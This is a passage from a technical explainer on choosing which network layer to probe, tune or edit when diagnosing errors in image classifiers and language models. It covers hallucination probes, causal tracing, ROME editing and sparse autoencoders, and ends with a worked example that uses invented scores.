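| block 1 | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| block 2 | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
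| block 3 | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| output layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| everything | 87.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.3% |

When the noise was in one of the three blocks, tuning that block was clearly better than tuning any other single part. Later layers compensated badly for earlier damage. When the noise was in the output layer, though, tuning block 3 did about as well as tuning the output layer, with a difference of 0.2 points, which is smaller than the standard errors. An earlier block can therefore compensate for a later fault. The best layer to tune was a good clue to the location of the damage in the first three cases, but in the fourth it could not distinguish block 3 from the output layer.

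Random noise in a single block is also an unusually localized fault. When training data cause an error, several layers may contribute to it, because all the layers learn from those data together. Under a pure distribution shift, the weights haven't changed, so no layer is damaged. Tuning the first block helps with blurred photographs because it can cancel some of the blur, even though that block was working as trained. Similarly, successfully editing a fact at one layer of a language model doesn't prove that the model stored the fact there.

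If the engineer has an older version of the network that didn't make the error, a more direct test is to copy its weights back one layer at a time. The old weights haven't adapted to a fault elsewhere, so they can't compensate for it as newly tuned ones can. The test can still miss the faulty layer. Yosinski and colleagues found that neighbouring layers adapt to each other in training, so an old layer may not work properly between two new ones.

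### Which layer to try first

The table below gives a starting order for experiments on image classifiers. In each case, the engineer should compare tuning the suggested layer with tuning at least one other layer and with tuning the whole network.

| Observed symptom | Layer to try first | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| errors on blurred, noisy or differently lit images | first block | fairly strong: two corruption datasets, hospital images and a proof, but almost no gain with one optimiser |
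| errors on new subgroups of known classes | a middle or late block | moderate: three datasets, one of them with a gain within the noise for one architecture |
| reliance on a known spurious cue, with balanced images available | output layer | strong: four datasets, two of which a second group also tested |
| reliance on a spurious cue, with very few balanced images | a new classifier one to three layers before the penultimate layer | moderate: three datasets, but only one paper and smaller gains for vision transformers |
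| labels that someone has renamed or swapped | output layer | strong for this narrow case: a large gain on one artificial dataset and a proof |
| wrong answers triggered by a planted mark | output layer | weak: two networks, with a large gain in only one |
| low accuracy on one label, with no known shift | no clear favourite | very weak: changes of at most 0.2 points in overall accuracy |

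## Choosing a layer in language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It adds one token to the text and repeats the process, so a wrong answer may take many steps to write and has no single output label like the digit 5. The model also computes a separate activation vector for each token at each layer. A 32-layer model reading a 20-token question computes 640 of these vectors, so an engineer has to choose a token position as well as a layer.

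### The residual stream

Each layer of the invented digit classifier replaces the activations of the layer below with new ones. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer adds to them instead. Researchers call the running total for a token the residual stream. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the vector for token i after layer l is, slightly simplified,

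h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

The term a comes from attention, which copies information from earlier tokens, and m comes from the layer's MLP, a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. The model predicts the next token from the last token's vector after the final layer.

Suppose layer 3 adds 2.0 to a token's vector along a direction that stands for French text, and no later layer writes along that direction. The 2.0 is still there after layer 30, mixed with everything that layers 4 to 30 have added. A probe on layer 30 could detect French perfectly, even though layer 3 added that information. The same vector can also hold the current word, an intermediate result such as the country a city belongs to, and an early prediction of the next token. MODE's picture of primitive features near the input and abstract ones near the output therefore fits a language model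 only loosely. Still, a layer can't hold anything that only later layers compute.

In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) discuss the proposal that the residual stream is a communication channel that layers read from and write to. They add that separate messages may overlap in this channel with no clear geometric boundary, so an engineer can't assume that each kind of information has its own block of neurons.

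### Middle layers and other tasks

The last layer prepares the next token, so its vectors may suit other purposes less well. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Layer by Layer* on 32 tasks that use vectors to classify, cluster, rank or compare English texts. They took vectors from every layer of several kinds of model. Pythia and Llama 3 predict the next token, BERT fills in gaps using the words on both sides, and Mamba replaces attention with another mechanism. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

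Picking the best of many layers after seeing the scores inflates small gains but has little effect on one as large as 16%. Other studies support the same conclusion. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) reports gains of at least 2% for three models. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review of studies that compare language models with brain recordings, finds that intermediate layers usually match the recordings best. The review also describes a study of multilingual models in which the vectors for different languages grew more alike up to about three-quarters of the depth and then diverged.

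Skean and colleagues link the middle-layer advantage to compression, which they measure by an entropy:

entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the token vectors' total squared length that lies along direction i. If four directions have equal shares, the entropy is log 4 ≈ 1.39. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 0.17. In Pythia the entropy drops sharply in the middle layers, which Skean and colleagues interpret as the model discarding detail while keeping what matters. But BERT's intermediate layers also beat its last one, even though BERT shows little compression, so compression can't fully explain why intermediate layers do better.

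The main exceptions in the same paper are four vision transformers whose accuracy on ImageNet rose all the way to the final layers. A fifth, which predicts the next patch of an image much as a language model predicts the next token, was most accurate in its middle layers. Skean and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than whether the data are words or pictures. However, none of these tasks involves the model's own mistakes, so a middle layer that summarises a text well may still reveal little about why the model continued it wrongly.

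### Probes that predict wrong answers

More direct evidence comes from probes trained to detect wrong answers, which many papers call hallucinations. For *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters write free-form answers to questions from ten datasets. They labelled each answer right or wrong and trained linear probes at every layer and at several token positions. Probes at middle to late layers usually worked best.

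The token position mattered a lot. In the sentence "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford", and the last token of the sentence comes several words later. The table gives scores for Mistral-7b-instruct, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Orgad and colleagues chose the best layer for each position on validation data.

| What the detector reads | Trivia | Pronouns | Mathematics |
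|---|---|---|---|
| end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| output scores of the exact answer, without a probe | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

An engineer who swept all the layers at the last token of the response would have missed the best signal on all three tasks. With Llama 3, the gain on trivia was much smaller, from 0.81 to 0.83. Extracting the exact answer also takes extra work, for which Orgad and colleagues used another language model.

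They then asked the model each trivia question 30 times to sort the errors. Probes scored 0.84 to 0.90 at recognising questions that drew many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 at recognising questions on which the model kept repeating the same wrong answer. This makes probes less useful for diagnosis, because consistent mistakes are the ones engineers would most like to trace.

Still, choosing the answer from the 30 that the probe rated most likely to be correct raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions that the model usually got wrong. As with the overthinking image classifiers, the hidden layers held better information than the output showed.

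A probe trained on one task rarely worked well on another. Most scores on unfamiliar datasets were above 0.5, but few beat the output scores, which need no training. The exceptions were tasks that use similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. The test also favored the probes, because Orgad and colleagues chose the layer and token position that suited the dataset being tested. They also counted a probe that ranked answers backwards as a success by turning a score of 0.3 into 0.7. An engineer would need labels for the new task to make either adjustment.

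### How far the best layer moves

Newer studies find that the best layer varies, but they find different patterns. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) compares three sizes of the Qwen3 model, with 28, 36 and 64 layers. The median best layer was 19 in the smallest, 25 in the next, and 53 or 57 in the largest, depending on the token position. The paper favors counting from the output because these layers are all 7 to 11 layers from the end, while their relative depth ranges from 68% to 89%. In the 64-layer model, choosing the layer at 69% of the depth would give layer 44, far from the best. The distance from the end still varies by task, with a median of 15 layers for trivia questions and between three and nine for medical ones.

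*Detection Without Correction* (2026) finds that the best depth varies "systematically with scale and architecture", from 9% in GPT-2 Small to 85% in Qwen2.5-7B. Its data support this only weakly, because two of the seven models break the pattern. The largest Pythia model peaked at 25%, and a smaller one peaked at the embedding layer, before any computation. The embedding result may be an artefact, according to the paper.

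Even within one model, the best layer can depend on the task. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) looks for signs of hallucination in one model's activations as it reads another model's text. The next table gives the layers where hallucinations were easiest to detect. RAGTruth is a collection of summaries, descriptions of data and answers to questions.

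| Reading model | Answers to questions | Checks of claims | RAGTruth overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17 (71%) | 20 (83%) | 9 (38%) |
| LLaMA-3-3B | 22 (79%) | 16 (57%) | 10 (36%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 (86%) | 14 (50%) | 5 (18%) |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 26 (81%) | 18 (56%) | 10 (31%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28 (67%) | 18 (43%) | 12 (29%) |

In every model, the best layer for the mixed collection is far too early for answers to questions. A search over pooled errors can therefore return a layer that suits none of them particularly well, much as MODE's search over all digits can return the wrong layer for digit 6.

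Choosing the wrong layer may do little harm if the layers near the best one are nearly as good. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found the best layer at 14 in a Llama model, 16 in a Mistral model and 18 in a Qwen model, and the layers around each also scored high. Averaging the predictions of several layers beat the best single layer in all nine test conditions, but only by 0.0004 to 0.0086. No fixed layer can be best everywhere, as the paper argues, but this matters little for detection when the differences are this small.

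In the same paper, about 200 neurons, or 5% of a layer, gave 98.3% of the full probe's score. However, the 20 most useful neurons changed with the data, and only four were the same across different rounds of cross-validation. A linear probe could read the signal even though it was spread over many neurons, which supports the main objection to the diffuseness argument.

Some probes work before the model has written anything. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) probes four medical language models immediately after the question and reports that layers 17, 14, 10 and 15 work best, each being just the highest-scoring layer in a sweep. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) tests five depths, from the first layer to the last, and finds that intermediate layers are consistently among the best. A probe at this position can stop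 a bad answer early. But as Orgad and colleagues point out, it can't distinguish between two sampled answers to the same question, because the model hasn't produced either yet.

Two papers describe ways to automate the choice. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses Bayesian optimisation, in which the results so far determine the next layer to test. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, proposes choosing the layer at the first effective peak in intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. Wang reports that this finds the best layer or one close to it. But intrinsic dimension, like Delve's saturation, doesn't depend on which answers are wrong, so two kinds of error in the same set of answers would get the same layer. Neither method saves much time in a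 model with 36 layers, because training 36 linear probes on saved activations is quick.

### Causal tracing

A probe finds information that the model may not use. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues developed for factual statements, instead measures how much one internal state affects the answer. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it needs three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally. The engineer saves every activation vector and the probability of "Seattle".
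2. In the corrupted run, the engineer adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses most of its information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the engineer replaces one vector, at one token and one layer, with its saved clean value. The rest of the computation continues from there.

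The indirect effect of that vector is

effect = P(Seattle, restored run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

For a similar prompt, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring one vector in the corrupted run raised the probability to 0.401, the effect would be 0.4. Repeating the restoration for every token and layer maps where the fact passes through the model.

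Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Most of this effect came from the MLPs. Restoring only the MLP contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only the attention contributions recovered up to 1.6. A second group of important states appeared in the last layers at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers.

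They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about a subject, and they tested this by changing the weights of one MLP. Their editing method, ROME, treats the MLP's second weight matrix W as a memory that turns a key k, which stands for the subject, into a value v, which holds facts about it. To store a new value v* under the key k*, it computes

W_new = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

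The matrix C describes which keys are common in ordinary text and helps the edit avoid disturbing them. Suppose C and W both leave every vector unchanged, the key for the Space Needle is (1, 0), and the new value is (3, 2). The edited matrix returns (3, 2) for that key and still returns (0, 1) for the unrelated key (0, 1). But a similar key, (0.6, 0.8), now gives (1.8, 2.0) instead of (0.6, 0.8), so an edit can also change the output for related subjects.

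Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and edits at layer 18 carried over best to reworded prompts. Layer 18 is close to the peak of the tracing map, which they took as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues compared averages, so Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing and editing results also match for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each fact at nine different layers. Many facts traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20, although editing usually targets layers 4–9. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect there (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

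They also measured how much of the variation in edit success each factor explains, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Predictor of edit success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| tracing effect | 0.016 |
| edited layer | 0.947 |
| both | 0.948 |

Once an engineer knows which layer was edited, the tracing effect explains almost no additional variation. The 0.947 is less impressive than it looks, though, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation probably comes from that one layer, which left little for tracing to explain.

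Other tests in the paper answer this objection. Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with three more editing methods and with different goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The edited layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving 41.5% for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore a fact under the same noise that tracing uses, a task with little practical value.

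Hase and colleagues base their explanation on the residual stream. Each layer adds to a shared total, so an edit at layer 6 can outweigh what layers 16 to 20 contribute about the same fact. Tracing shows which layers a fact passes through, but editing works wherever a change can override that fact. They limit the conclusion to simple facts in two fairly small models.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edit at given locations in a model. They found that edits at random locations could change the model's behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model. A successful edit is therefore little evidence that the behaviour resides at the edited location. Similarly, a later layer can compensate for a fault in an earlier one.

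### Later tests of tracing

If tracing doesn't pick the layer for each fact, a single well-chosen layer might work for all of them. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts at every layer of three models and compared the best layer for each fact with the best fixed layer. On most of their five datasets, the fixed layer succeeded more than 95% of the time. The next table shows the two cases where the fixed layer did worst, both on a dataset of biographies.

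| Model | Best layer for each fact | Best fixed layer | Layer from causal tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.890 | 0.826 | 0.689 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.930 | 0.854 | 0.682 |

Datta and colleagues chose the fixed layer using the test facts, which makes it look slightly better than it is, but they found that a layer chosen on another dataset usually worked well too. The fixed layer beats causal tracing by 14 to 17 points, which is too much to be a result of this choice. They also propose estimating the layer from gradients, without making any edits.

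Other papers choose layers fact by fact. *HiEdit* (2026) learned to edit facts about music mostly at layers 20 and 24 of Llama-3-8B, and facts about diseases at layers 14 and 15. It did better than choosing layers at random, but that is an easy comparison, and Datta and colleagues' results suggest that one good fixed layer might do nearly as well. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) found that editing a selected layer worked better than editing ROME's preset one. Editing the neighbouring layers as well worked better still, but that gain may come simply from changing more weights.

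Tracing has worked better in models that handle sound or images. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better at layers and words with larger tracing effects. Like Meng and colleagues' result, this compares averages, so it doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues' result for individual facts. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing layers chosen by tracing scored 75.0 on one measure of generalisation, compared with 70.9 for editing the last three layers. Choosing layers separately for each input raised the first score to 76.3 but lowered another measure of generalisation from 93.3 to 91.1.

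Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. Tracing and editing both identified early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token. The two ranges overlapped but didn't match exactly, so they chose the layers to edit by testing them directly.

Their results also show that a failed intervention doesn't prove that the layer was the wrong choice. Edits worked for one-token answers but became much less reliable as answers got longer, because the method computed each edit only for a completely blank answer, while the model also processes partly filled ones. When Park and Jo included partly filled answers in the calculation, edits at the same location recovered most of the lost performance.

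Tracing therefore gives a reasonable first guess at the region and the token position, but it doesn't replace testing the layers themselves, which Hase and colleagues' results also support.

### Sparse autoencoders and trait directions

Layer choice also matters for tools that look for features without a list of known errors. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that an engineer trains on one layer's activations. It rewrites each vector x as a sum of a few feature vectors from a long list:

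x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ, with most of the a's equal to zero

The engineer can look for features that are active when the model makes a certain error. A trait direction is a single vector that represents an unwanted property, such as toxic language. The engineer can use it as a probe or subtract it from the activations to steer the model away from the trait.

Wattenberg and Viégas explain why the best vector for detecting a trait may differ from the best one for controlling it. Suppose layer N copies information about the previous token into the current one, after transforming it by a matrix A:

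new vector(i) = old vector(i) + A × old vector(i−1)

If a vector v marks a toxic word before layer N, then after layer N the model has two toxicity vectors, v for the current word and Av for the previous one. A sparse autoencoder trained after layer N may learn them as separate features, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. One trained just before layer N would find only v.

Suppose v = (1, 0), Av = (0, 1), and a harmless "the" follows a toxic word. After layer N, the vector for "the" contains (0, 1), so a probe trained on that token learns to detect Av. Subtracting (0, 1) from every token stops the probe from detecting toxicity at "the". But the toxic word's own vector only changes from (1, 0) to (1, −1), and its first component still marks it as toxic. If later layers rely on that component, the model's behaviour may hardly change.

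Removing v from the toxic word before layer N would prevent both copies. But at that depth, the vector for "the" carries no sign of toxicity, so a probe on it would fail. In this example, the right layer for detecting the trait from the last token is one layer after the right layer for removing it.

Wattenberg and Viégas present their account as speculative, but they cite four studies in which the best vector for prediction differed from the best one for steering. The layer with the highest probe accuracy may therefore not be the best one for steering. Testing the probe's direction at a few earlier and later layers takes little extra work. With sparse autoencoders, training on more than one layer would also show whether several features are echoes of a single one.

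### A procedure for language models

The first step is to define the error narrowly. Suppose a 32-layer model, when asked for the capital of a country or state, often names its largest city instead, such as Sydney for Australia. Grouping all wrong answers together would mix this error with misspellings and invented places, which may show up at other layers. On 400 validation questions, the model makes the largest-city error 120 times and other errors 20 times.

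The engineer then trains probes at every layer and at three token positions to separate largest-city errors from correct answers. No place should appear in both the training and the validation questions, or a probe could succeed by memorising names. The next table gives invented scores for six of the layers.

| Layer | Place name | End of question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
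| 12 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 24 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 32 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Reporting the whole table is more useful than reporting only that layer 24 is best. Layers 20 and 24 score almost the same, and probing at the answer instead of the end of the question improves the score more than switching between these layers. The highest score is also partly luck because the full sweep includes 96 probes, so the engineer should compare it with the best score from the same sweep on shuffled labels.

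The answer token is the best place to detect the error, but an intervention has to come earlier because by then the model has already written "Sydney". The engineer could take the difference between the mean vectors for correct and wrong cases at the end of the question, add it at one layer at a time, and count the errors on the same 400 questions for each layer.

| Intervention at the end of the question | Largest-city errors | Other errors |
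|---|---|---|
| none | 120 | 20 |
| layer 12 | 75 | 24 |
| layer 20 | 88 | 23 |
| layer 24 | 112 | 21 |
| layer 12, random direction of equal length | 118 | 25 |

Editing works best here at layer 12, although probes detect the error more easily at layers 20 and 24. The engineer would therefore correct the model at layer 12 and monitor it at a later layer. Editing along a random direction, as a control, removes almost no largest-city errors, so the effect at layer 12 depends on the direction. A successful edit at a layer doesn't show that the error arises there.

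Finally, the engineer keeps the layer, position and direction fixed and tests them on new places and new wordings. If largest-city errors fall from 100 to 70, the reduction is 30%, compared with 37.5% on the validation set. A somewhat smaller reduction is normal after choosing the best of several layers, but a fall to only 97 would suggest that the choice was overfitted to the validation questions. The engineer should also test the probe separately on the new questions, and again before anyone uses it on a different task, such as naming who wrote a book. If the probe does no better on that task than the model's output probabilities, the engineer should repeat the sweep for it.
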